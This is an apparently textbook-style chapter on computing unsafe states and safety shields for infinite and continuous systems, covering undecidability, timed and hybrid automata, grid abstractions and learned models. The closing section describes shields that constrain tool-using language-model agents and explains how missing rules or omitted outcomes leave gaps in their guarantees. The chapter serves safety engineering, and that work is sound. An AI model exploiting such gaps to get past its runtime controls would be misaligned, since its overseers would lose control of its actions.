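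Computing the set of unsafe states can fail when the state space is infinite. The backward computation may never end, and even all its rounds together may miss some unsafe states. The sets it produces may have no finite description. For some kinds of system, no algorithm can decide whether a given state is unsafe.

### Rounds that never end

Suppose we extend the 1,000-state chain so that its states are all the natural numbers. State 0 is still the only fail state, and every other state n leads to n − 1. Every state is unsafe, because a run from n fails after n steps.

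Applying Φ k times to the empty set gives {0, …, k − 1}. Each round adds only one state, so the iteration never reaches the fixpoint. A program can confirm that state 1,000 is unsafe after 1,001 rounds, but it can never establish by iterating that all states are unsafe. Whenever it stops, every state it has found is unsafe, but infinitely many unsafe states are missing.

Computing the safe states instead does not help. That computation starts with all the natural numbers and removes one per round, so it cannot reach the correct answer, the empty set, in finitely many rounds.

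### When infinitely many rounds are not enough

Suppose we add a state called "start", in which the agent may choose any natural number n and then moves to state n. Whatever it chooses, it fails n steps later, so "start" is unsafe. But no round adds "start", because after k rounds the set is {0, …, k − 1} and the agent can still choose k. The union of these sets therefore contains every natural number but not "start".

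This union is not a fixpoint, because applying Φ once more adds "start", from which every choice now leads into the set. This extra round comes after infinitely many others, which is why the iteration of Cousot and Cousot may continue beyond infinitely many steps.

The rank of "start" is ω, the first infinite ordinal, which is greater than every whole number. The opponent's strategy of always lowering the rank still works, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. In the example, the rank drops from ω to n as soon as the agent chooses n. But there is no longer a limit on how long the agent can delay failure.

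An action with infinitely many outcomes does not cause this problem. If the opponent instead of the agent chooses the number, "start" has a single action with infinitely many outcomes. One of them is 0, so "start" joins the set in the first round after the fail state.

If every state has only finitely many actions, the union of the rounds, V, is always the least fixpoint:

1. Every state in V is also in Φ(V). The state entered in some round, so it belongs to Φ(X) for an earlier set X. Since V contains X, Φ(V) contains Φ(X).
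2. Every state s in Φ(V) is also in V. If s is a fail state, it entered in the first round. Otherwise each of its actions has an outcome in V, and we pick one such outcome for each action. There are finitely many of these outcomes, so one of them entered last, say in round r. All of them are in the set after round r, so s enters in round r + 1 at the latest.
3. V is therefore a fixpoint. Every other fixpoint contains all the rounds, as shown earlier, and so contains V.

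The proof uses only one outcome of each action, so the number of outcomes does not matter. Step 2 fails for "start" because its outcomes 0, 1, 2, … enter the set one after another, and none is the last to enter.

An operator is *continuous* if applying it to the union of a growing sequence of sets gives the union of the results. Step 2 shows that Φ is continuous when each state has finitely many actions. The operator for supervisory control is continuous even with infinitely many events, because it adds a state whenever at least one uncontrollable event leads from that state into the set.

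### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in an interval, so an agent that steers has infinitely many actions. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, gives a condition under which the rounds still lead to the right set. He considers systems of the form

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)

where x is the state, u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance. The question is whether the controller can keep the state inside a given region forever. His backward step is the operator Ψ, so each round can only remove states from the region.

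Bertsekas shows by example that some states can remain after every round without being safe. From such a state, the controller can avoid failure for any number of steps fixed in advance, but not forever. This is true of the state "start", where the controller can avoid failure for a million steps by choosing a number above a million.

His condition concerns the sets C_n, where C_n contains the state-action pairs after which the agent can avoid failure for at least n steps. If these sets are non-empty and compact from some n onwards, the states that remain after every round are exactly the safe ones. For ordinary numerical quantities, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

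Suppose that in state s the agent has, for each n, an action u_n that is good for n steps. By compactness, a subsequence of these actions converges to some action u, and (s,u) belongs to every C_n, so u is good for any number of steps. Every outcome of u also survives every round, so the agent can keep choosing actions this way forever.

An example shows what compactness adds. In the starting state, the agent chooses the first value of a number x. After that, x doubles at every step, and the system fails when x exceeds 1.

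- **Any x above 0 and up to 1:** The agent can delay failure as long as it likes by choosing a small enough number, but it always fails in the end. Better and better choices such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 approach 0, which it may not choose.
- **Any x from 0 to 1, including 0:** The set of choices is now compact. The agent chooses 0, which stays 0 after doubling, so the starting state is safe.

No finite round adds the starting state in either version. Leaving that state out is correct if the agent may choose 0 and wrong if it may not.

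Bertsekas verifies the condition for finite systems and for a class of continuous ones in which the next state is a continuous function of the state and action, plus a disturbance. The sets of permitted states and available actions must be compact, but the set of disturbances need not be, just as the number of outcomes did not matter in the proof for finitely many actions.

The condition does not guarantee that the rounds end. In the doubling example, the rounds find the values above 1, then those above 1/2, then those above 1/4, and so on. Bertsekas proves that the surviving sets come as close as desired to the set of safe states, but a program that stops early still counts some unsafe states as safe.

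### Sets without a finite description

A program cannot list an infinite set, so it has to store a formula that describes it, such as "x > 1/4". There are too few formulas to describe every set, because the formulas of a language can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Cantor proved that the subsets of an infinite set cannot. The method therefore depends on whether the sets that arise in the computation have formulas.

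Suppose a state consists of a natural number x and a real number y. At every step x falls by 1 and y halves. When x reaches 0, the system fails if y is at least 1, and otherwise stays in that state forever. A state is then unsafe if and only if y ≥ 2^x.

Each round adds one more line to the description, such as "x = 3 and y ≥ 8". After any number of rounds, finitely many linear inequalities describe the set computed so far. But no finite number of them can describe all of U, because its boundary grows exponentially.

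A language that includes powers of 2 can describe this set. However, the program must also apply Φ to a formula and determine whether the result describes a larger set than before. Both tasks become harder, or impossible, as the language becomes richer. Known procedures can do both for linear inequalities over the integers or the real numbers.

When the variables are numbers, a program removes the quantifiers in Φ by *quantifier elimination*, a procedure that turns a formula with quantifiers into an equivalent one without them. It cannot remove them by trying 0 and 1, as it does with yes/no variables.

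Another approach is to settle for a simple set of states that are certainly safe. Bertsekas does this for linear systems with bounded disturbances. If a linear control law can stabilise the system without disturbances, and the controller may use large enough actions, then a linear control law can keep the state inside some ellipsoid forever. A single matrix describes the ellipsoid and can be computed efficiently by recursion. Every state inside the ellipsoid is safe, but some states outside it may also be safe.

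A neural network can also serve as the description. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) train one to classify state-action pairs as safe or unsafe in systems with continuous states and finitely many actions. To keep training away from the fixpoint in which everything is unsafe, they supply examples known to be safe. Any other fixpoint still guarantees safety, as in the finite case. But training checks the recursive equation only at sampled states, so a trained network may violate it elsewhere.

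### Systems that no algorithm can decide

A *counter machine* is a computer with a finite program and two counters that hold natural numbers. Each line of the program can add 1 to a counter, halt, or test a counter, jumping to another line if it is 0 and subtracting 1 from it otherwise. Such a machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer with unlimited memory can.

We can turn a two-counter machine into a safety problem. A state consists of the current line and the values of both counters. Each state has one action with one outcome, which is the machine's next step. The fail states are the ones where the machine has halted, so a state is unsafe exactly if the machine eventually halts from there. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide for every system of this kind whether a state is unsafe.

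Each state has only one action, so the union of the rounds is U. After each round, a formula with linear inequalities describes the states found so far. But no program can always tell whether a given state will be added in a later round.

A program can confirm that a state is unsafe by running the machine from that state until it halts. It can also confirm that some states are safe. For example, if the machine returns to the same line with the same counter values, it will loop forever. But no method can confirm every safe state. If one could, a program could run it in parallel with the machine. One of the two would always finish, so the program would decide the halting problem.

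A safe state may have no proof of its safety, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a system. With infinitely many actions, confirming that a state is unsafe can be difficult too. Proving that "start" is unsafe, for example, requires an argument that covers infinitely many choices.

### Access rights in operating systems

The same obstacle arises in computer security. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe access rights by a table with a row for each subject, such as a running process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as "read" or "own". Commands check that certain rights are present, then add or delete rights or create or remove subjects and objects.

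Suppose Sam creates a file and wants to let Joe read it. He may first want to know whether the right to read it could then spread to somebody else. In the terms used here, a state is a table, and failure means that a command enters the right into a cell that did not contain it. The opponent makes all the choices, since users may run commands in any order and nobody in the model tries to stop them. To make the question useful, we first remove all trustworthy users from the table, including Sam, who could pass on the right himself.

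Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer this question for every system of commands. Their proof represents a Turing machine, a computer with an unlimited tape, as a table of rights:

- Each cell of the tape is a subject, which owns the subject for the next cell.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that this subject has to itself.
- The machine's internal state is a further right, held by the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
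- When the machine moves past the last cell used so far, a command creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. There is even one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm gives the correct answer for all starting tables.

If no command can create subjects or objects, the table cannot grow and the question becomes decidable. It is still as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

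The question is also decidable if each command performs only a single operation, a restriction that Harrison and colleagues consider unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the original proof of this result and corrected it. The original proof treats deletions as irrelevant, but under Harrison and colleagues' own definition, deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak.

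It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to ambiguity in grammars. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet most programming languages have grammars that people can prove unambiguous.

### Clocks and queues

A *timed automaton* is a state machine with clocks that all run at the same rate. A transition may depend on the clock readings and may reset some of the clocks to zero. The three-second valve rule, for example, needs one clock, which is reset whenever the valve opens or closes. Clock readings are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states. The agent also has infinitely many options, because it may wait for any length of time before it acts.

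Asarin and colleagues prove that the safety problem for these systems is still decidable. The conditions in a timed automaton compare clocks, or differences between clocks, with whole numbers up to some k. A *zone* is a set of states that such comparisons can describe.

With one clock and k = 3, the comparisons can distinguish only eight groups of readings: the four exact values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the three gaps between them, and everything above 3. Every zone combines some of these groups, so there are 2^8 = 256 zones. This total grows quickly with more clocks and larger numbers, but it remains finite.

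The backward step turns a zone into another zone. This relies on the clocks running at the same rate, which keeps the difference between any two clocks constant while time passes. The set of states presumed safe can only shrink from one round to the next, and there are only finitely many such sets, so the computation must end.

The backward step must also account for waiting. Waiting is acceptable if the system stays in the current set forever, or until the agent can take an action that keeps it there. Asarin and colleagues require every cycle of transitions to take a minimum amount of time, so that neither player can win by stopping time, for example by taking infinitely many actions within one second.

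An order on the states can also ensure that the rounds end. Suppose a state records the lengths of several queues, and a longer queue is never an advantage. As in the scheduling example, a program then has to store only the easiest unsafe states. Dickson's lemma, a result about lists of natural numbers, guarantees that there are finitely many of these and that the set of unsafe states found so far cannot keep growing forever. If the program can calculate each backward step, the computation stops with the exact answer.

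### Quantities that change at varying rates

The level in the simplified water tank can rise by up to 2 litres per second or fall by up to 1, so it is not a clock. *Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata* (Benerecetti, Faella and Minopoli, 2011) studies systems with such variables. In each mode, such as "valve open", linear inequalities limit how fast the variables can change, and the environment chooses the actual rates. The controller can take certain transitions between modes.

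Let L be the level of the tank in litres and c the number of seconds since the valve last moved. Apart from the failures at 0 and 100 litres, the unsafe states are:

| Valve | Unsafe if c is less than 3 and |
|---|---|
| open | L ≥ 94 + 2c |
| closed | L ≤ 3 − c |

A backward step that accounts for the passage of time finds both regions in one round, and the next round adds nothing. The result agrees with the earlier table for whole seconds and litres, and also covers all the values in between. For example, if the valve has been open for 1.5 seconds, any level of 97 litres or more is unsafe.

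In other systems of this class, the rounds never end. One example is the chain of natural numbers, which belongs to the class because a transition may subtract 1 from a variable. Even the simpler question of which states a linear hybrid automaton can reach is undecidable. Benerecetti and colleagues prove that each round of their procedure finishes and that the answer is exact if the whole procedure stops.

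The hardest part of a round is determining where the environment can drive the system into a bad region before the controller can escape. An earlier algorithm by Wong-Toi gave wrong results if the region to be avoided on the way was not convex, for instance if it had two separate pieces. Non-convex regions are likely to arise during the computation even if the original safety requirement is convex.

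Exact procedures are too slow for many realistic systems, but Benerecetti and colleagues argue that these procedures are still useful as a standard for measuring approximate tools.

### Proving many rounds at once

Every state in the chain of natural numbers is unsafe, because the number falls at each step and must eventually reach 0. *Attractor acceleration* lets a program use this kind of argument instead of running infinitely many rounds. *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) introduced it for games in which one player tries to force a visit to a target. It can be applied to unsafe states by making the fail states the target and the opponent the player who tries to reach them.

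The argument takes the form of an *acceleration lemma*, which has three parts. For the chain, they are:

| Part | Meaning | In the chain |
|---|---|---|
| base | states where the argument ends | n = 0 |
| step | how the values change each time | the new n is smaller than the old |
| conclusion | states from which repeating the step must lead to the base | every n |

Before using the lemma, the program checks that the base lies within the set it has already found, and that the player who wants to reach the target can enforce the step every time, whatever the other player does. The program can then add all the states in the conclusion at once.

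This can also solve the problem of the state "start". Once the lemma has added all the natural numbers, one ordinary round adds "start".

In the main example of Heim and Dimitrova, the state is an integer x, and the environment picks an integer i in each round. If x is at most 42 or i is 0, the system reaches its target. Otherwise it replaces x by either x + i or x − i. The ordinary computation first finds x ≤ 42. The next round gives the formula

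for every i: x ≤ 42 or i = 0 or x + i ≤ 42 or x − i ≤ 42

Quantifier elimination simplifies this to x ≤ 43. The following rounds give x ≤ 44, x ≤ 45 and so on. A lemma with the base x ≤ 42 and the step "x becomes smaller" adds every value of x at once. The system can enforce the step by subtracting i if i is positive and adding i if i is negative.

The second check is needed because the system may be unable to force the moves that lower x. Suppose i = 0 no longer led to the target. The environment could then pick 0 every time, and x would never fall, even though the game still contains moves that lower it. Without the check, we would wrongly add every x above 42. Acceleration methods for ordinary programs do not need this check, because an ordinary program has no opponent and so does not have to enforce its steps.

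The prototype performed better than existing tools on standard benchmarks and solved several new problems outside their scope. To find lemmas, it solves the game symbolically to derive constraints on the unknown parts, then passes these constraints to an automatic solver. In large games, the constraints can become too complicated to solve.

*Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) reduces this problem by looking for lemmas in small parts of the game. Its example is a robot that has to collect a requested number of samples from a mine and return to base. At each step in the mine, the robot can collect at least one more sample. The ordinary computation finds that the robot can finish if it has the requested number, then if it is one short, then two short, and so on without end.

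The lemma that the number of samples keeps rising involves only the mine, so there is no need to search the whole game for it. To find such useful parts, the program first solves a finite abstraction and identifies the moves that matter there. It then saves each local result and uses it in the full game. The new implementation finished within minutes on almost all of the paper's benchmarks, where existing tools failed.

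The tool *Issy* (2025) builds on both methods. It also handles games in which the system may choose any real numbers as the next values of its variables. The 2023 prototype could not represent such games.

Heim and Dimitrova (2026), in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*, build complicated lemmas from simple ones. In one example, the system must lower a number y to 0. It can lower y only when a second number, x, is at most 0 or the environment allows it. Each time y falls, the environment resets x to any value it chooses. Otherwise the system can lower x while y stays the same.

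The system always succeeds, but the environment can make each stage arbitrarily long. The state where y is 2 and x is 0 is not in any finite round, for the same reason as "start". The proof combines two simple arguments: at each step, either y falls, or y stays the same and x falls. The 2026 method finds this combination automatically, while earlier tools fail on the example.

The new method can also reuse an argument with a different target. In a second example, the system must return to a certain place infinitely often while keeping a third number at −200 or above. The earlier method has to find nearly the same lemma again for −200, −199, −198 and so on. The new method finds a general version once, and each of the roughly 200 remaining computations then takes a single step. In the paper's experiments, the new method solved games that no current tool could, and was competitive with existing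 tools overall. Because the general problem is undecidable, the search for a lemma can still go on forever.

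## Building a finite model of the real system

A program computes U exactly for the model it receives, but no finite model matches a real drone or water tank in every detail. Depending on what the model adds or leaves out, a mismatch can let the agent fail or only make it more cautious than it needs to be.

### Which errors are safe

Take two models with the same states. Let U be the set of unsafe states in the first model and U′ the set in the second.

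- **Extra outcomes or fail states:** If the second model has everything in the first plus further outcomes or fail states, then U ⊆ U′.
- **Extra actions:** If the second model has everything in the first plus further actions, then U′ ⊆ U.

To prove the first statement, let Φ and Φ′ be the operators of the two models and X any set of states. A fail state of the first model is also a fail state of the second, and an action with an outcome in X keeps that outcome in the second model. So Φ(X) ⊆ Φ′(X). Taking X = U′ gives Φ(U′) ⊆ Φ′(U′) = U′. By the proof of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, U lies inside every set X with Φ(X) ⊆ X, so it lies inside U′.

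Extra actions have the opposite effect because they make the condition "every action has an outcome in X" harder to meet. So Φ′(X) ⊆ Φ(X), and the same argument with the models swapped gives U′ ⊆ U. As before, each state must have at least one action in both models.

A model therefore errs safely if it includes every real outcome, every real fail state and no action that the agent lacks. It can omit some of the agent's actions and include outcomes that never occur. If an action has no outcome in U′ in such a model, it has none in reality either, so an agent that follows the model's table of permitted actions stays outside U′.

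The following table shows what happens to the six-state system after one change at a time.

| Change | Unsafe states |
|---|---|
| none | 0, 3, 4 |
| a in state 2 can also lead to 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| state 5 is also a fail state | 0, 3, 4, 5 |
| state 3 has a third action, which leads to 5 | 0, 4 |

Suppose action a in state 2 can lead to state 4, but the model omits this outcome. In the real system, both actions in state 2 may lead to 4, so state 2 is unsafe. State 1 is unsafe too, because its actions lead to 2 and 3. Only state 5 remains safe. A shield computed from the original table would let the agent alternate between states 1 and 2, although it could enter state 4 each time it left state 2. Omitting one of the 13 real transitions makes the model wrong about two of the three states it treats as safe.

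Modeling an action that the real agent doesn't have is just as dangerous. If the model includes the third action in state 3 but the agent can't take it, the shield permits b in state 1. The agent then arrives in state 3 without the action it needs to escape.

If a model adds some outcomes and omits others, U may be too large in one place and too small in another, and these errors do not cancel out.

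### Dividing a continuous space into cells

The same rule justifies abstractions, finite models in which each state stands for many real ones. For real-valued quantities, the usual abstraction is a grid. The program divides the space into cells and treats each cell as a state, as follows:

- A cell is a fail state if it contains at least one real fail state.
- A cell is an outcome of an action if the action may lead there from at least one state in the current cell.
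- An action is available in a cell only if it is available in every state of the cell.

This errs on the safe side because it has the same effect as adding an opponent who can move the system anywhere within its current cell before and after each step. The opponent's power only adds outcomes to the real system, so it can only enlarge U. It also makes all the states in a cell equivalent, so the program can merge them into one.

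For example, an agent has a position x and fails if x is below 1. The action "hold" moves it by at most 0.1 in either direction. The action "up" adds 0.3 with the same error, so x rises by between 0.2 and 0.4. Every position from 1 upwards is safe, because the agent can always choose "up". In the true system, "hold" is forbidden only when x is in [1, 1.1).

| Cell | "hold" leads to positions between | "hold" is |
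|---|---|---|
| [1, 2) | 0.9 and 2.1 | forbidden |
| [2, 3) | 1.9 and 3.1 | permitted |
| [1, 1.1) | 0.9 and 1.2 | forbidden |
| [1.1, 1.2) | 1.0 and 1.3 | permitted |

With cells of width 1, "hold" is forbidden throughout [1, 2), so an agent at 1.9 has to move up although it is in no danger. With cells of width 0.1, the table of permitted actions is the same as in the true system. Cells of width 0.01 would not improve the table in this example, and "hold" would have 21 possible outcomes instead of 3.

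The position of the cell boundaries also matters. With cells of width 0.4 that start at 0, the cell [0.8, 1.2) contains fail states, so the model treats every position in it as a failure, including the safe positions between 1 and 1.2. The grid of width 1 treats those positions as safe. This problem can't happen if the program splits each existing cell into smaller ones, because splitting removes outcomes and fail states from the model, so the set of positions the model treats as unsafe can't grow.

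Making the cells of a grid one tenth as wide multiplies their number by 10^d in d dimensions. If the grid starts with 20 cells along each dimension, the total grows from 400 to 40,000 in two dimensions, and from 64 million to 64 trillion in six. The number of transitions may grow even faster, because the outcomes of each action also spread over more cells.

### Choosing better coordinates

Changing the coordinates can sometimes replace using a finer grid. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a system that has only one action and circles a round obstacle at the centre of a square. The system always stays at the same distance from the centre, so every state outside the obstacle is safe.

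A grid of 16 square cells makes every state look unsafe. Cells that overlap the obstacle count as unsafe, even though they also contain states outside it. The circular motion leads from neighbouring cells into these cells, so the neighbours count as unsafe too, then their own neighbours, until no safe cell is left.

In polar coordinates, a state consists of an angle and a distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so no cell outside the obstacle leads to one that overlaps it. The computation stops with only the original fail cells marked.

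Brorholt and colleagues tested the method on three larger systems.

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|---|
| satellite avoiding obstacles | angle and distance | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 |
| pole balanced on a cart | angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 |

The satellite can also move inwards or outwards. The new coordinates cut the time to compute its shield from 161 seconds to 10. A controller that learned to visit targets earned a reward of 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the shield from the original grid and 1.50 with the new shield. The original grid wrongly marks a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, which may explain the low reward with its shield.

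In the ball example, the player has to keep the ball bouncing by hitting it downwards, which is possible only at a height of at least four metres. The ball's energy per kilogram at height p and velocity v is 9.81p + v²/2, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. Using energy and velocity as coordinates cut the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. Energy and height do not work as coordinates because they do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. The grid then has to allow for both, and every cell becomes unsafe.

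No useful constant was available for the pole, so the researchers ran three rounds of the backward computation on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the rough boundary, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve. Three rounds are not enough for a guarantee, but the researchers used them only to find the coordinates. They prove that any choice of coordinates gives a safe result if the program then accounts for all outcomes, although a bad choice makes the shield more restrictive.

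### Sampling the outcomes

To build the grid correctly, a program must find every cell that an action may lead to. This is easy for "hold", but much harder for a ball that loses a random amount of speed at each bounce. The problem is undecidable in general for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes. Brorholt and colleagues report that a method with guaranteed bounds took 41 hours for the bouncing ball, compared with 19 minutes for simulation.

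*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that places evenly spaced sample points in each cell, simulates each action one or more times from every point, and records the cells in which the simulations end. After the shield is computed, a second program merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger regions, without changing the shield.

| System | Cells | Time for the shield | Regions after merging |
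|---|---|---|---|
| bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
| random walk with a deadline | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |
| water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

The converter took the longest, even though it had far fewer cells than the bouncing ball. This was partly because the results of its actions vary widely, so the tool simulated each action 20 times from every sample point instead of once. With energy coordinates, the tool needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds for the ball.

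Simulation can miss outcomes, which is the dangerous kind of error. Suppose the tool simulates "hold" once from each of three points in the cell [1, 1.1), at 1, 1.05 and just below 1.1. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely, the chance that no simulation ends below 1 is 1/2 · 3/4 · 1, or 37.5%, and in that case the tool would wrongly permit "hold". With 20 simulations from each point, this chance falls to about three in a billion.

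But repetition helps much less if the dangerous outcome is rare. If the error is −0.1 once in 10,000 steps and otherwise zero, sixty simulations would miss the failure more than 99% of the time. Whether sampling finds an outcome depends largely on its probability, which has no effect on U.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested the finished shields in 10,000 simulated runs each and found no failures. With 99% confidence, this limits the probability of failure to 0.053% per run. The paper also gives a safety level of 99.47%, probably a misprint for 99.947%. The limit applies only to the policies tested, whereas a true shield protects every policy, including one that often visits states where the model is wrong.

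Users of the tool also have to make two decisions that can affect safety:

- **Limits of the grid:** A ball may move faster than the grid allows. Treating everything outside the grid as a failure is cautious, and the shield then forbids hitting the ball when it is already too fast. Treating the outside as safe permits more, but the user needs a separate reason to believe it.
- **Variables left out:** The tool sets every omitted variable to its initial value. This is harmless for a variable that only counts costs. If the variable affects safety, the model covers just one of its values and misses the outcomes of the others.

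### Shields without a grid

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) avoids cells by writing the safety requirements as formulas over real numbers. Before the agent runs, a program checks whether the requirements are *realizable*, meaning that for every possible observation and every possible content of the shield's memory, some action satisfies all of them. If they are, the agent will always have an allowed action, and checking one step ahead is enough. If not, the designer has to change the requirements, because the method does not compute which states are unsafe.

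While the agent runs, a solver replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, such as a slightly smaller turn. The method needs a model of the movements that matter for safety. The check is guaranteed to finish only if the current values and the chosen action determine the next values of the variables in the requirements.

In the main experiment, a robot had to reach a target in an unknown environment, using laser sensors that measured the distance to obstacles in a few directions. One set of requirements ruled out collisions. Another stopped the robot from repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps, so that it wouldn't move back and forth forever.

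The second set can leave the robot without any permitted action if the shield's memory is too long. With a memory of 100 steps and the finest division of the actions, the shield always found a permitted action in 500 test episodes. The check showed that it could still run out of permitted actions, a design error that testing would have missed.

The shield eliminated collisions for four of the five trained agents. The fifth, which had no access to the sensor readings, crashed in 78% of its runs without a shield and still crashed in about 1% with a shield that used both sets of requirements. Kim and colleagues attribute these remaining crashes to the robot's limited view and say that more sensors would prevent them. The proof covered the sensor readings, but an obstacle could lie where no sensor was pointing. In a second environment, where the positions of all agents were known, the shield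 prevented every collision.

### Learning the model from data

If nobody knows how the system behaves, one can record its behaviour and list the outcomes that occur. *ProbGuard* (2025), which learns models of language-model agents from their recorded runs, warns that sparse data can make reachable states look unreachable. An outcome with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 observations. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 observations, and no finite number of observations can rule out the outcome completely.

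A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about what the data do not show. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, assume that the system's behaviour changes smoothly from one state to the next, with a known limit on how irregular it can be. Each observation then restricts what can happen in nearby states. They also assume a known maximum size for the random disturbances.

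A permanent guarantee requires the error to have some maximum. If the error of "hold" and "up" followed a normal distribution, either action could move the agent below 1 from any position. Every position would then be unsafe, and an agent that stayed within a bounded region would eventually fail with probability 1.

The program uses the data to estimate where each action leads and how large the estimation error may be. It divides the space into cells and calculates a range for the probability of moving from one cell to another. The range allows for the estimation error, the disturbances and the size of the cells. The program then removes actions until the probability of breaking the safety rule is below a chosen limit (5% in the experiments), even for the worst probabilities within the ranges.

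For a two-dimensional system, building the model took about 16 minutes and computing the shield took less than a second. The system then stayed within its safety rules in all the simulations, which started from a million random states and lasted 1,000 steps each.

A more realistic test used a satellite whose state had six dimensions, including its power level and the speed of the reaction wheels that turn it. The satellite had 35 actions, and the researchers collected 125,000 data points for each. The model had 51,450 states and took 17 hours to build, while the shield took less than five minutes. The shield guaranteed safety only for the next two steps, and in 20.4% of the states, no action had even this guarantee. When the researchers simulated 1,000 satellites that chose actions at random for ten orbits, all survived with the shield and none survived without it.

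When Reed and Lahijanian asked for safety at all times, the program found no safe action anywhere. They suspect that the model's states contain too little information, since the states record, for example, how fast the wheels turn but not in which direction. Merging situations that behave differently gives each action more possible outcomes than it has in reality, which makes the result too cautious to be useful but not dangerous.

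### Agents that cannot see the full state

An agent with limited sensors may not know which state the system is in. The backward computation still works if each state of the model is a *set* of states the system might be in. After every action, a program collects all the states the action could lead to from those in the set, then removes any that conflict with the new observation. A set counts as a fail state if any state in it is a fail state.

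An agent that doesn't know which state it is in may be unsafe, even if it would be safe in each possible state once it knew. For example, if the coin in the coin game is hidden, the set of possible states contains both "heads showing" and "tails showing", and each answer fails in one of them.

With n states there are up to 2^n − 1 such sets, so the computation can take exponential time. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, nevertheless computed shields for six grid tasks within a few minutes each. Over 5,000 training episodes, agents without a shield broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes on average, while agents with one never did. Giving agents the set of possible states without blocking any actions did not keep them safe.

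The researchers also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. The agents broke the rule in 1,867 of the 5,000 episodes when the researchers switched it off at once, but in only 27 when they phased it out.

Carr and colleagues prove that a shield remains valid if the model contains transitions that the real system lacks. (Their sentence introducing the theorem states this backwards, but their formal definition is correct.) The result applies only to avoiding failure. If the agent must also reach a goal, an extra transition may give the model a route to the goal that the real system lacks, so their theorem for goals requires the model to have exactly the real transitions.

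Tracking the possible states can also reveal that the model is incomplete. If an observation rules out every state in the set, the model must be missing a real outcome or observation. When the state is fully visible, a program can check for missing outcomes by comparing each actual outcome with the list T(s,a). Either check may come too late to prevent a failure, but finding a gap shows that the guarantee no longer applies.

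### Models of tool-using language models

A tool-using language model acts by calling software, for example to delete a file or book a flight. Its text history can grow without limit, so a finite model has to keep only the facts that matter for safety. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) take these facts from a written manual. One example is a manual for business travel with three rules:

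- The agent must check the distance before booking.
- It may not book a flight for a journey of less than 500 kilometres.
- It may book business class only for an urgent reason and if no economy seat is available.

A program translates the rules into a finite game. Each state records which requirements still apply to the rest of the task. The actions are tool calls, including one called "done" that ends the task, and the outcomes are the software's possible replies. The program marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. For instance, "done" is unsafe until a booking has succeeded. A separate program checks details such as the booking class, because including them in the game could make it infinite.

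The tests covered eight areas of work from three benchmarks. Small models with the shield followed the manuals better than larger commercial models without one. But the guarantee depends on the translation, which language models produce and check against example runs. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't prove that the translation captures every rule. If it misses a rule, a fail state is also missing, so the shield may permit calls that the manual forbids.

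*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) learns a model from recorded tool calls. A state is a list of yes/no facts, such as whether the agent can write files or is in a protected folder. The actions are types of tool call, plus a "halt" action that hands control to a human. Since halting is always possible and safe, U contains only the failure states themselves. The shield allows some risk but limits the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

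For every state-action pair, an engineer lists the possible outcomes, and the program estimates their probabilities from the records. Listing extra outcomes is safe, but omitting a possible one invalidates the guarantee. The facts must also contain everything in the history that affects the next state. If they capture this only approximately, the calculated risk must include an extra margin.

Listing a harmful outcome matters even if it has never occurred. Suppose a call has three possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and all of its 1,000 recorded uses were harmless. If the model has 100 state-action pairs and the required confidence is 95%, Baheri and Wei's formula still allows an almost 7% probability of harm for each use. If the engineer leaves the harmful outcome off the list, the calculated probability is zero, whatever the true risk.

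In a test with a simulated file system, the shield limited the risk from a hazard that did not appear in the records. A method that relied only on the recorded frequencies classified the system as safe and then failed. The researchers used their shield with seven agents, six of them based on openly available language models, and observed no failures in 1,050 episodes. They did not have to recompute the shield for each agent, because the guarantee covers every agent that takes only permitted actions.
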